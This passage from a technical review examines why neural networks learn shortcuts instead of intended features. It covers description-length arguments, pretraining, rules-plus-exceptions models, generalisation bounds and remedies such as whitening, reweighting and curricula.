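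To estimate each rule's description length, they used prequential coding on datasets where they had shuffled every feature except the relevant one. In prequential coding, networks trained on earlier examples predict the labels of later ones. The description length was the total extra loss compared with the final network, so a rule that networks learn from few examples has a short description length. They estimated each rule's loss per example on new images from the original mixture. They also included partly trained versions of each rule, such as one that detects only the rough shape of a digit.

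They then trained ordinary networks on datasets of many sizes. To see which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. In the first setting, the networks switched from colour to digits as the dataset grew. In the second, their reliance on digits peaked at intermediate sizes, and with more data they switched to the watermark. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. With noisier colours, the networks switched to digits earlier, and larger watermark banks delayed the switch from digits to the watermark. The real switches were more gradual than predicted, since a network can use both features at once.

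This is strong support for the trade-off, but "simple" here means quick to learn. The description lengths come from how quickly networks learn each feature alone, so they are closer to a measure of availability than of program length. The experiment shows that we can use learning speed and predictivity together to predict which feature a network will use when it could use more than one, but not that networks are biased towards rules with short programs.

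The theory also treats the features as separate, so each candidate rule uses its own cues and ignores the others. That assumption suits a digit with an artificial colour and watermark, but a bird's bill, plumage and surroundings are each partly predictive and hard to separate. Marty and colleagues expect that a learner would often combine such features. They tested only networks with two hidden layers on small images, because estimating description lengths requires training many networks from scratch.

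### Whether pretraining makes the right rule cheaper

The length of a description depends on what the learner has already learned. Marty and colleagues suggest this is one reason *pretraining*, or training on a large general dataset before the task of interest, can help. A network that has already learned to recognise bills and feet needs less new information to classify birds by them. If pretraining cut the robust rule in the invented example from 900 bits to 300, the rule would beat the shortcut from about 570 examples instead of 2,300. But pretraining could also shorten the all-cue rule, which would lower the upper end of the range.

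They did not test this suggestion, but an older study of language models came close to doing so. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, trained on about 30 billion. They then trained each model further on sentence-classification tasks that two rules fitted equally well. Each of the 20 pairs of rules had a surface rule, such as whether the sentence contains "the", and a grammatical one, such as whether the main verb ends in "ing".

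When both rules fit every training example, all versions except the public one clearly favoured the surface rule. The public version often chose the grammatical rule, but far from consistently. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced up to 1% of the training examples with ones that contradicted the surface rule, to find how many it took before the models began to favour the grammatical one.

We can roughly convert these points into description lengths by assuming that the models minimise the combined length of the rule and its list of exceptions. In a training set of 10,000 examples, recording which ones break the surface rule takes about 110 bits if there are 10, 290 bits if there are 30 and 800 bits if there are 100. A model that switches to the grammatical rule somewhere between 10 and 30 exceptions therefore acts as if that rule were 110 to 290 bits longer than the surface rule.

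| Words of pretraining | Contradicting examples at the switch | Implied extra length of the grammatical rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | switch not complete at 1% | over 800 bits |
| 10 million or 100 million | 0.3% to 1% | 290 to 800 bits |
| 1 billion | 0.1% to 0.3% | 110 to 290 bits |
| About 30 billion | partway through the switch at 0% | near zero |

The results go in the direction Marty and colleagues would expect, but the figures average over very different tasks. For example, the models rarely relied on sentence length but strongly tended to classify by whether a sentence was in title case.

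Most of the models could learn the grammatical rules perfectly well when no surface rule was available, even after little pretraining. They could therefore extract the grammatical features long before they came to prefer them. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) offers a partial explanation of why pretraining helps at all. Models of this type pretrain by predicting hidden words, so they can learn to estimate a misleading word from its context, which reduces their reliance on the word itself.

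Pretraining doesn't always make the intended feature the simpler one. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports description lengths for ten pairs of features in the language model GPT-2. The spurious feature had the shorter description in five pairs and the longer one in the other five.

The evidence from photographs is less encouraging. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* tested an image network pretrained on ImageNet and found that, in both Waterbirds and CelebA, labels based partly on the shortcut were still more available to the network than the true labels. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), ImageNet pretraining helped a ResNet-50 on CelebA but did not bring it close to the robustness of a generative classifier, which learns what each class looks like and had trained only on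 CelebA.

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) proposes that pretraining helps networks extrapolate to unfamiliar inputs but can't correct a bias in the data for the final task. This is compatible with the RoBERTa results, since most of those models still needed some counterexamples. Pretraining can also add shortcuts, and according to *LEVI* (2024), further training on data without those shortcuts may fail to remove them.

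### Learning a rule together with its exceptions

Sometimes the right answer is a rule plus a list of exceptions. English speakers add "-ed" to "jump" to form the past tense, but they have to memorise that "go" becomes "went". A neural network stores the rule and the exceptions in the same weights, so memorising the exceptions could damage the rule. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a model of this problem that is simple enough to solve mathematically.

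Each input x in their model is a list of d random numbers. A share 1 − ε of the training labels follows a rule,

y = sign(w* · x)

where w* is a fixed list of weights that the learner doesn't know. The remaining labels are "facts", each +1 or −1 at random. The learner doesn't know which labels are facts, so to the learner they look exactly like noise. The difference lies in the scoring. The learner must apply the rule to new inputs and also recall the random labels it has seen.

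A linear classifier can't learn both the rule and the facts well. If its weights match w*, it gets about half of the facts wrong, and changing the weights to fit the facts makes it apply the rule less accurately.

Kernel regression can do better. It predicts by comparing a new input with every training example, and it behaves like a very wide network in which only the last layer learns. Let ρ be the overlap between two inputs, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For this problem, all the kernels that Farné and colleagues consider act like

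K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

where μ₁ and μ⋆ set the strength of the linear and nonlinear parts. With 10,000 input numbers, two random inputs typically have an overlap of about 0.01, so ρ² is only about 0.0001. The nonlinear part is therefore tiny except when an input meets its own stored copy. It can store the label of one example with little effect on predictions for new inputs, while the linear part learns the rule.

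The two parts have to be in the right proportion. With squared error, the weight penalty λ that gives the best accuracy on new inputs satisfies

λ + μ⋆² = μ₁² · (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

as long as this makes λ positive. The nonlinear part thus does some of the work of the penalty. If μ⋆² equals the whole right-hand side, no penalty is needed. The learner then recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any of these kernels can with squared error. When 10% of the labels are facts, this requires μ⋆² to be about 0.94 times μ₁².

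For a wide ReLU network whose first layer stays random, the ratio is only about 0.36. Such a network needs a penalty to learn the rule as well as possible, and the penalty makes it forget some of the facts. If the ratio is too high, the learner recalls every fact but applies the rule less accurately.

With 10% facts and about 2.2 training examples per input number, the best kernel under squared error gets 20.8% of new inputs wrong. The best possible learner gets 20.1% wrong, so memorising the facts adds very little error here. The relative gap grows with more data, because quadrupling a large training set halves the kernel's error but cuts the best possible error to a quarter. Farné and colleagues prove the slower rate for squared error and find numerically that hinge loss gives nearly the same rate. They don't know whether any network can reach the faster rate and still recall the facts.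 Saravanan's *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers* addresses a related question for transformers that learn their own features. It proves that, for squared loss, the penalty for combining exact recall with the best possible rule equals a measure of how well the facts can be localised.

Farné and colleagues also ran a test with photographs, in which the task was to tell cats from dogs and memorise random labels for 1,228 automobiles. Fixed kernels showed the same trade-off as in the theory. The researchers then trained a four-layer convolutional network, froze its features and refitted the last layer with different penalties. The version with the best accuracy on new cats and dogs still recalled every automobile label. A two-layer network also improved on fixed features but kept some of the trade-off. The random labels were all for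 automobiles, which look nothing like cats or dogs. Exceptions that resemble the regular cases, as "go" resembles other verbs, may be harder to keep separate.

The rules-and-facts model contains only one rule, so any pattern the learner finds is the right one. When the data also contain a shortcut, a network that can store exceptions can keep the wrong rule. A network trained on Waterbirds, for instance, could keep "water means water bird" as its main rule and store the few water birds on land as exceptions.

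## Does simplicity explain generalisation or only describe it?

Ge and colleagues proved that a learner finds the true model, but only by assuming that the true model is the simplest one that fits. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (2026) that popular explanations of deep learning make a similar assumption without defending it. In their view, researchers identify some property that trained networks tend to have, such as a small weight norm, then call that property simplicity and treat the name as a reason to expect good predictions.

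### What classical theory proves

Statistical learning theory studies the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a model's error on the training data and its error on new data from the same distribution. If someone picks a model before seeing any data, its gap shrinks as examples accumulate, by the law of large numbers. But a learning algorithm picks its model after seeing the data, and if it has enough candidates, some bad ones will fit the training data by luck.

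The classical solution is to limit the flexibility of the class of candidates. For two-way classification, the usual measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines can separate some sets of three points in a plane in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. The central theorem is that enough examples guarantee a small gap for all models in the class at once, whatever the distribution, if and only if the VC dimension is finite. Classes with a lower dimension need fewer examples.

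A class of models can have a low VC dimension even if the individual models are complicated. For example, any class of ten functions has a VC dimension of at most 3. Conversely, the waves sin(αx) have infinite VC dimension, even though they have only one adjustable number, α.

The theorem also doesn't determine which class to use. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with arithmetic modulo 19. Suppose an unknown function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits, and it returns 9 for 0. The first function belongs to the class a₁x + a₀ and the second to the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, each of which has 361 members. A bound based on class size is therefore the same for both, as long as the choice of class doesn't depend on the data.

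Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that low error on new data requires a hypothesis class that suits the problem. But they argue that the guarantee of a small gap between training error and error on new data does not require assuming that the world is simple.

### From simple classes to simple models

Modern networks don't fit this classical explanation. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on random labels, and the networks fitted them almost perfectly. These networks can therefore learn an extremely flexible class of functions, yet they predict well when trained on real labels. Turning off weight decay and other common ways of limiting complexity lowered their test accuracy only slightly.

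The newer explanation is that training selects a simple model from the many that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues divide this explanation into three claims: training prefers some fitting models over others, the preferred models are simple, and simple models predict well. They object mainly to the third claim. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model to generalisation as firmly as the classical theorem does for the simplicity of a class of models. Without one, they write, "it is the name 'simplicity' that does the work". They criticise Wilson, Goldblum and colleagues, and Mingard and colleagues, among others.

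### Real data are compressible

Goldblum and colleagues defend the third claim by pointing to the data. Almost none of the labellings that the no-free-lunch theorem averages over can be compressed. For a random list of yes-or-no labels, the chance that a program at least 100 bits shorter than the list can produce it is at most 2⁻⁹⁹, or about one in 6 × 10²⁹.

Real labels, however, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on image and tabular datasets, compressed the networks, and used their predictions to encode the labels. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets, the encoding was much shorter than a plain list of labels. For the image datasets, it was still much shorter when they included the size of the compressed network and the decoding program.

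They also tested whether a preference for simplicity helps outside the domain a network was designed for. They turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into images with one pixel per column. Small convolutional networks, which are designed for photographs, still predicted well even though neighbouring pixels had no special relationship.

These results are good evidence that real problems are unlike the average problem in the no-free-lunch theorem. But a shortcut, such as the background in Waterbirds, can also make labels compressible, so compressibility shows that there is a pattern without showing that the pattern is a general mechanism.

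### A bound for an individual model

There is also a theorem that applies to individual models, as Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out. It works as follows:

1. Before seeing the data, give every possible model h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1.
2. For any one model, the chance that its true error rate exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²), where n is the number of independent examples.
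3. Choose t separately for each model so that this chance equals δ · P(h). The chance that any model exceeds its limit is then at most δ.

Solving for t gives a bound that holds for all the models at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

To favour short descriptions, set P(h) = 2^(−K), where K is the model's description length in bits. Then ln(1/P(h)) is K · ln 2. For a 10,000-bit model, this is about 6,931. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. With a million examples, the error rate therefore exceeds the training error by at most

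√(6,934 / 2,000,000) ≈ 0.059

or 5.9 percentage points.

The formula does not include the number of weights in the network, but it gives a useful limit only if the network compresses well. A million weights stored at 16 bits each take 16 million bits, for which the formula gives a useless limit of more than 200 percentage points. The shortest description is no longer than any compressed file, apart from a small correction. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

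In a footnote, Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that the numbers from such bounds are informative, but object that the bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior (the weights P). The link to generalisation therefore depends on an assumption about the problem. Wilson had stressed that the bound holds under any prior, and that a bad prior only makes it loose.

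Once a network has low training error and compresses to a small file, the bound holds without any further assumption that the world is simple. But the bound doesn't explain why such a network exists or why training found it. Sterkenburg and colleagues understate what theory can prove about an individual model, but they are right that the explanation is incomplete.

The theorem also gives short descriptions no special status; it requires weights that do not depend on the training data. Goldblum and colleagues apply it with equal weights to 100 million candidate models, some of which could be very complex. With 20,000 validation examples, they calculate a gap of less than 3.4 percentage points at 99% confidence. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) treats the description-length rule as a case of the classical theory in which each class contains one model.

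The bound is also weak for networks that fit noisy labels and still predict well, which is the case that most needs explaining. Suppose random errors flip 10% of a million yes-or-no labels. A network that fits them all needs about 469,000 bits to store which labels are wrong. The bound then allows a gap of about 40 percentage points between training and test error. If the network follows the right rule on new examples, the real gap is only about 10 points, because 10% of the new labels are wrong too.

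### The bound covers shortcuts too

All these guarantees assume that the test data come from the training distribution. On a million photographs with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as Waterbirds, a 10,000-bit rule that uses only the background would have a training error of 5%, so the bound would limit its error on new photographs from that mix to 10.9%. If each kind of bird instead appeared equally often on land and water backgrounds, the rule would be wrong half the time. The bound adds the same 5.9 points to the training error of a 10,000-bit rule that recognises the birds, so we can't use it to predict which of the two rules will still work after the mix changes.

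*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) makes this point formally and shows how the shortest rule can be a shortcut. Suppose the task is to recognise strings of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If the training data contain every string of up to four symbols, the only positive examples are 01 and 0011. A rule that lists those two strings can be shorter than one that compares the numbers of 0s and 1s. The list fits the training data perfectly but wrongly rejects 000111.

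Yang and colleagues also trained small transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One network read the entire record of the calculation so far, while the other read only the part that belonged to the current subproblem. They prove that a network reading everything can imitate the restricted one with a description longer by at most a constant factor plus a fixed amount, so the description-length bounds for the two are similar.

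On calculations no longer than those in training, both networks were at least 99.6% accurate. On calculations 1.5 to 2 times as long as the training limit, the restricted network was still 99.6% accurate, but the unrestricted network's accuracy was 14.2%. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to shortcuts in the surrounding text, such as an earlier value that happens to equal the answer. The length test alone doesn't show that shortcuts were the cause, because the unrestricted network also had to read much longer inputs than it had trained on, while the restricted network mostly did not.

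### Short in which language?

The if-then rules for parity showed that description length depends on the language. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any prior can count as a preference for simplicity, because some code gives its most probable outcomes the shortest codewords. If someone could choose the code after training, a network that had memorised a million random labels could get a one-bit codeword. The formula would then limit its gap to 0.14 percentage points, although the real gap is about 50. The bound doesn't apply here, because a code chosen to suit the trained weights depends on the training data.

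The usual reply to the language problem is the invariance theorem. Description lengths in two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. Wilson estimates this constant at no more than kilobytes, which is negligible beside terabytes of data but can matter a great deal with less data. The table gives the largest gap the formula allows at 95% confidence, in percentage points.

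| Description length | 10,000 examples | 1 million examples | 100 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 bits | 58.9 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| With a 1-kilobyte translator | 79.0 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| With a 10-kilobyte translator | over 100 | 17.7 | 1.8 |

The constant matters even more when we compare two rules. In the invented example with the two nature reserves, the robust rule was 800 bits longer than the shortcut. A one-kilobyte translator is 8,000 bits long, so a change of language could make the robust rule the shorter one. With enough data, the shortcut's errors outweigh any such constant, but if both rules fit every example, the choice of language alone determines which is simpler.

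Ebtekar and colleagues propose replacing absolute simplicity with *accessibility*, the length of a description for a learner that can use all the information it already has. For example, describing the text of *Hamlet* to a computer with no stored information takes a large file, but the title is enough if the computer already has a copy. They prove that no predictor can beat a version of Solomonoff induction with a bias towards accessible descriptions by more than the amount of extra information about the data that the predictor already contains.

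This gives a principled reason to let the measure depend on what the learner already knows, and it fits the evidence that pretraining can change which rule a network learns. But the guarantee is only relative to other predictors, so they may all predict poorly. A shortcut may also be the more accessible rule, for example if a network already recognises lakes but not birds' bills.

### What an explanation would need

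To explain generalisation by simplicity, researchers would have to choose a measure of simplicity, including its description language, before seeing which networks generalise. They would also need evidence that training favours functions that are simple by that measure. Mingard and colleagues come close to meeting both conditions for small networks, but they chose the target functions themselves.

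For real problems, an explanation also needs a reason why the target is simple by the same measure. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three possibilities. One is that the world is simple in general, which they find too sweeping to explain much. Another is that people collect and organise data in ways that create simple patterns. The third is that particular domains have their own kinds of structure. As an example, they discuss work by Batterman and Woodward that traces the success of image networks to statistical regularities in natural images.

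The third possibility is the easiest to test, and the answer may differ between domains. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks suits image classification but not tasks such as learning from tables. This finding is compatible with the success of convolutional networks on tables, because a network can do much better than chance without the best bias for the task.

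To explain out-of-distribution generalisation by simplicity, we would have to show why networks prefer simple solutions, and also that the general mechanism is simpler than any shortcut that fits the training data equally well.

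## Can changes to training steer networks away from shortcuts?

If simplicity bias causes shortcut learning, changing the bias without changing the training data should change which features a network uses. Experiments on activation functions and on a network's last layer come close to this test. Most practical remedies instead change the data so that the shortcut predicts the label less well, which could help even a learner with no preference for simple functions.

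### Learning the activation function

Since the strength of simplicity bias depends on the activation function, Teney, Jiang and colleagues, in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), searched for the best function for each task. They described an activation function by its height at about 50 evenly spaced points, joined by straight lines, so it could take almost any shape. An inner loop trained a network from random weights with the activation function fixed. An outer loop then measured the network's loss on separate validation examples and adjusted the heights to reduce it. Each round used new starting weights and a new split of the data, so that the function would also work in later training runs.

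The learned activation functions hardly improved on ReLU for classifying small images, such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a smoothed version much like GELU, which is already widely used. The simplicity bias of ReLU networks therefore seems to suit these tasks well.

It suited the same images less well when the network had to output the digit as a number instead of choosing among ten classes. A 3 and an 8 look alike, but their outputs have to differ by five. Learned functions gave clearly better accuracy here, and networks whose output rose and fell more between training examples tended to do better.

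On 16 tabular datasets, ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and ReLU networks did quite well on some. On addition modulo 27, a network with a learned activation function found the general rule about ten times faster, without the long delay of grokking. The learned functions for modular addition looked like sine waves, which would suit the trigonometric method that Nanda and colleagues found. A short program can compute modular addition, but the output oscillates, so a bias towards more oscillating functions helped the network learn a rule that is simple in terms of program length.

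To test shortcuts, Teney and colleagues used collages like those of Shah and colleagues, in which either a handwritten digit or a CIFAR-10 photograph was enough to predict the label. A ReLU network again used only the digit. The team then optimised an activation function on validation collages in which only the photograph predicted the label. Networks trained with this function on the original, ambiguous collages relied much more on the photograph. The training data and optimiser were the same, so the activation function must have caused the change.

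But the validation collages in effect determined which feature the search would favour. And with enough training, the network went back to relying mainly on the digit, so the order in which networks learn features matters as well as the architecture.

### Stronger and weaker bias in larger image models

Chang and colleagues varied the simplicity bias of CLIP models, measuring simplicity by how strongly a network responds to gradual changes compared with fine detail. They replaced ReLU in CLIP's ResNets with a smoother function, then fine-tuned the models on CIFAR-10. The table shows results for the smaller ResNet, with accuracy in percent. The new photographs come from CIFAR-10.1, a later test set for the same classes. The attack uses the network's gradients to make small changes to each image.

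| Activation function | Response to gradual changes ÷ response to fine detail | Original test | New photographs | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.59 | 96.0 | 90.2 | 41.2 |
| Slightly smoother | 2.01 | 96.2 | 90.9 | 40.7 |
| Smoother | 2.24 | 96.4 | 91.4 | 28.1 |
| Smoothest | 2.39 | 96.7 | 92.3 | 26.6 |

Networks with a stronger simplicity bias did better on new photographs but worse under adversarial attack. The worse performance under attack fits Shah and colleagues' suggestion that simplicity bias makes networks easier to fool. However, a smoother network may also have gradients that are easier for an attacker to follow. An attack that used only the network's output scores, not its gradients, gave mixed results.

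The best strength of the bias also depended on the task and the architecture. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the ResNets did best on average with only slight smoothing. A vision transformer, which started with a stronger bias, did best when Chang and colleagues weakened that bias slightly. These benchmarks don't isolate a known shortcut, so the results are better evidence about how strong the bias should be than about its role in shortcut learning.

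### Removing the last layer's preference

The last layer of a classifier is linear, which makes its bias easy to analyse and to remove. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, studied linear classifiers trained on the internal features of a network. Training usually favours small weights. If one direction in the features varies ten times less than another, it needs a weight ten times as large to have the same effect on the output. With a penalty on squared weights, that costs 100 times as much. In general, the penalty is proportional to

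Σ v_k² / λ_k

where λ_k is the variance of the features along direction k and v_k measures how much that direction contributes to the output. High-variance directions are therefore cheap to use. Holstege and colleagues call them simple, although this is closer to availability than to a short description. *Whitening* rescales the features so that every direction has the same variance and none are correlated, which reduces the penalty to Σ v_k².

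On Waterbirds, whitening raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points, and it also helped on CelebA. The photographs were the same with and without whitening, and the method used no information about the shortcut. This is good evidence that the last layer's bias toward high-variance features causes part of the problem. It doesn't explain why the earlier layers represent the background with such high variance.

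Whitening did not significantly change worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words are the shortcut, although it did shift the classifier towards lower-variance features. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in this sense, and that some pairs can't be judged without them.

### Training against the easy feature

Other methods change the objective that training minimises. *Diversity training* trains several networks and adds a penalty when they work in the same way. One version compares their input gradients, which measure how much each network's output would change if part of the input changed. If one network responds mainly to the background, another can reduce the penalty by responding to the bird. Training networks separately and combining their answers is not enough, since Shah and colleagues found that such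 ensembles can still rely on the simple feature, as can adversarially trained networks.

Diversity training can uncover useful features, as Morwani and colleagues showed with a second Waterbirds network that classified well using information the first had neglected. But the method only produces a set of candidate networks, and choosing the one that uses the right feature still requires outside knowledge or examples in which the shortcut fails.

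Researchers who already know the shortcut can penalise it directly. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a method that first finds a direction v in the network's activations that represents the shortcut. It then fine-tunes the network to minimise

cross-entropy loss + λ · (∇f · v)²

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is large if moving the activations along v would change the answer. The method works only as well as v represents the shortcut, and a related method that removes v altogether can also remove useful information.

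The choice of objective also matters in distillation, where a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (Wu, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) used collages of two pictures in which the position of a patch of random pixels could also reveal the class. When the patch's position revealed the class to both networks, the student learned to rely on it and ignored the pictures, much as the teacher had. Also training the student to match the teacher's input gradients or internal features often reduced this bias but did not eliminate it.

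### Rebalancing the data

The best-known remedies give more weight to examples in which the shortcut fails. Sagawa and colleagues introduced the Waterbirds dataset to test one of these, *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO). It divides the data into groups, such as water birds on land, and gives more weight to groups with high loss. *Just Train Twice* trains one network normally, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. *Deep feature reweighting*, introduced in 2022, keeps a trained network's earlier layers and retrains only the last layer, using data with equal numbers of examples from each group.

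Balancing the groups makes the shortcut uninformative, so success with balanced data shows that the shortcut's predictivity matters but gives little information about simplicity. The success of last-layer retraining shows that the earlier layers already represented the birds. This agrees with Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that much of this information survives until near the end of the network.

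Last-layer retraining had seemed to work even on data as unbalanced as the original training set, which suggested that retraining itself might correct the bias. To test this, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) varied the balance of the training and retraining sets separately, with rare groups ranging from 5% of the size of the common ones to the same size. Retraining brought significant gains only when the retraining set was better balanced than the training set. Hill and colleagues had expected a different explanation, in which training squeezes each class's features together and retraining undoes the resulting bias, but they did not find this squeezing within the usual length of training.

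Some methods balance the groups without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, retrains the last layer, weighting each photograph in proportion to e^(−γp), apart from a correction for class size. Here p is the probability that the original network gave to the right answer, and γ is a constant. With γ = 4, a photograph with p = 0.1 counts about 30 times as much as one with p = 0.95. Photographs with misleading backgrounds tend to have a low p, so they get more weight.

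Explicit balancing needs group labels and enough rare examples. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 photographs of water birds on land, so a balanced subset with four equal groups would have 224 photographs. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that the groups become even smaller when there are several shortcuts. Two classes and three independent yes-or-no shortcuts would produce 16 groups.

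Delzer and Bender compared several methods on small datasets with a strong shortcut in both the training and validation sets. Methods that used explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than group DRO and deep feature reweighting. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which edits each image just enough to change the network's answer. A person who knows the task, or an unbiased model, then checks the edit. If it changed only the shortcut, the edited image is added to the training set with its original label. This adds examples to the rare groups and can work even when those groups are empty.

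Bender also helped develop this method, so the comparison is not fully independent. Delzer and Bender found that it was hard to choose settings reliably for any method when the validation set had too few rare examples. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) tests a method that changes how a convolutional network combines its features, and reports better results than group DRO, reweighting and subsampling on six standard image benchmarks.

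### When imbalance helps

A network trained on balanced data can also fail to learn the right rule. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers on lists of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was the parity of their sum, and the shortcut was the parity of the largest number. The list 3, 8, 12, 5, 1 sums to 29, so its label is odd, but the shortcut gives even because the largest number is 12.

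Each training set had 16,384 lists, and the shortcut was right for 50%, 70% or 90% of them. The shortcut was wrong on every test list. A run counted as a success if the network classified all 2,048 test lists correctly at any recorded point. The table shows what percentage of 30 runs succeeded.

| Network | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one attention head | 33 | 7 | 0 |
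| One layer, two heads | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Two layers, one head | 10 | 27 | 53 |
| Two layers, two heads | 0 | 43 | 77 |

More imbalance kept the one-layer, one-head networks relying on the shortcut but helped the two-layer networks find the true rule. Chou and Hoang propose that *shortcut saturation* explains the benefit. As in gradient starvation, the network first learns the shortcut, and the exceptions then dominate the gradient. A network with enough capacity then builds a circuit for the true rule rather than just memorising the exceptions.

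Some measurements fit this account. At 90%, the two-layer, two-head networks first learned to attend to the largest number. In successful runs, attention on that number later fell to about 22% on average, compared with 62% in failed runs. At 50%, these networks never formed a strong shortcut circuit. But Chou and Hoang did not intervene on the gradients, so their evidence for the mechanism is correlational.

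The gradient measurements may also just reflect stalled training. When the shortcut fits 90% of examples, a network that knows only the shortcut minimises its loss by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.9. Its error is then 0.1 on each example that fits the shortcut and 0.9 on each exception. Examples that fit are nine times as common, so the total error is the same for both groups. In the trapped one-layer, one-head networks, the gradient from exceptions was 8.8 times as large as the gradient from other examples and pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction, as we would expect if training had stalled. In the two-layer, two-head networks the ratio averaged 16.8, but this was measured at the end of training, when most runs had already found the true rule at some point.

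Results with three classes are even harder to explain by saturation. In one task, the label was the sum's remainder after dividing by 3, and the shortcut was the first number's remainder after dividing by 3. Two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in 0% of runs when the shortcut was right a third of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. They succeeded in 90% when it was right half the time and in 93% when it was right only 15% of the time. At 15%, the shortcut only made one of the three answers less likely, so using it alone could not bring the loss close to zero.

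Another possibility is that an informative shortcut helps the network start learning the rule. To use the shortcut, the network has to learn the parity or remainder of individual numbers, which it also needs for the sum. A shortcut that is right only as often as chance gives no such help. On this account, the networks that failed the parity task at 50% failed to learn a hard rule, since the parity of the largest number predicted nothing there. With smaller numbers, from 0 to 10, two-layer, two-head networks found the rule in all ten runs even at 50%.

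The successes were often unstable. When Chou and Hoang quadrupled weight decay, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head runs still reached perfect accuracy at 90%, but 15 of those later fell back almost to the shortcut. Weight decay had helped the general rule replace memorised answers in modular addition, but here it may have favoured the shortcut because the shortcut needed smaller weights.

More layers did not always help either. When the label was the remainder when the sum was divided by 3 and the shortcut used the largest number, the best one-layer network succeeded in 50% of runs, compared with 27% for the best two-layer network.

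Chou and Hoang did not test group DRO or reweighting, so their results don't show that these methods fail. They also trained their networks from random weights, whereas a network pretrained on ImageNet may only need to rely more on features it already has. Balanced data can teach it to do so, but may not be enough for a network that still has to learn those features.

### Rules before exceptions

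The order of training examples can also affect whether a learner moves beyond a simple rule. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort eight drawings of bugs into good and bad. The bugs varied in wings, antennae and body pattern. One of these features gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two.

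Each person completed 240 trials, a quarter of them with exceptions. One group saw no exceptions at first and more as training went on. Another group had the reverse order, and a third had the same mixture throughout. The researchers also trained a small ReLU network on each person's sequence. The table shows the percentage who followed the rule and its exceptions in a final test.

| Training order | People | Networks |
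|---|---|---|
| Rule first | 65.3 | 51.4 |
| Same mixture throughout | 44.4 | 41.3 |
| Exceptions first | 19.4 | 29.2 |

When the mixture stayed the same throughout, people and networks at first got the exceptions wrong more often than chance, which suggests they were applying the one-feature rule to every bug. Starting with the rule strengthened this early bias but led more learners to the full solution by the end.

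Recent practice could explain part of this, since half the trials in the last block of the rule-first order were exceptions. To check, Rubruck and colleagues gave each network another block with the usual mixture. The benefit for exceptions shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points, and the harm from the exceptions-first order disappeared.

They argue that learning a one-feature rule compresses the network's internal representation. The other two features then produce little activity and weak gradients, which makes them hard to recover. Gradually adding exceptions helps the network represent those features again.

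In one test, networks first learned either a one-feature rule or an XOR rule, which needs two features. The effective number of dimensions in the hidden layer was 1.09 after the one-feature rule and 2.93 after XOR. The rule-first order then improved accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 points in networks trained on the one-feature rule and by 1.8 points in those trained on XOR. In an experiment with 1,027 people, the benefit was also larger after training on a one-feature rule.

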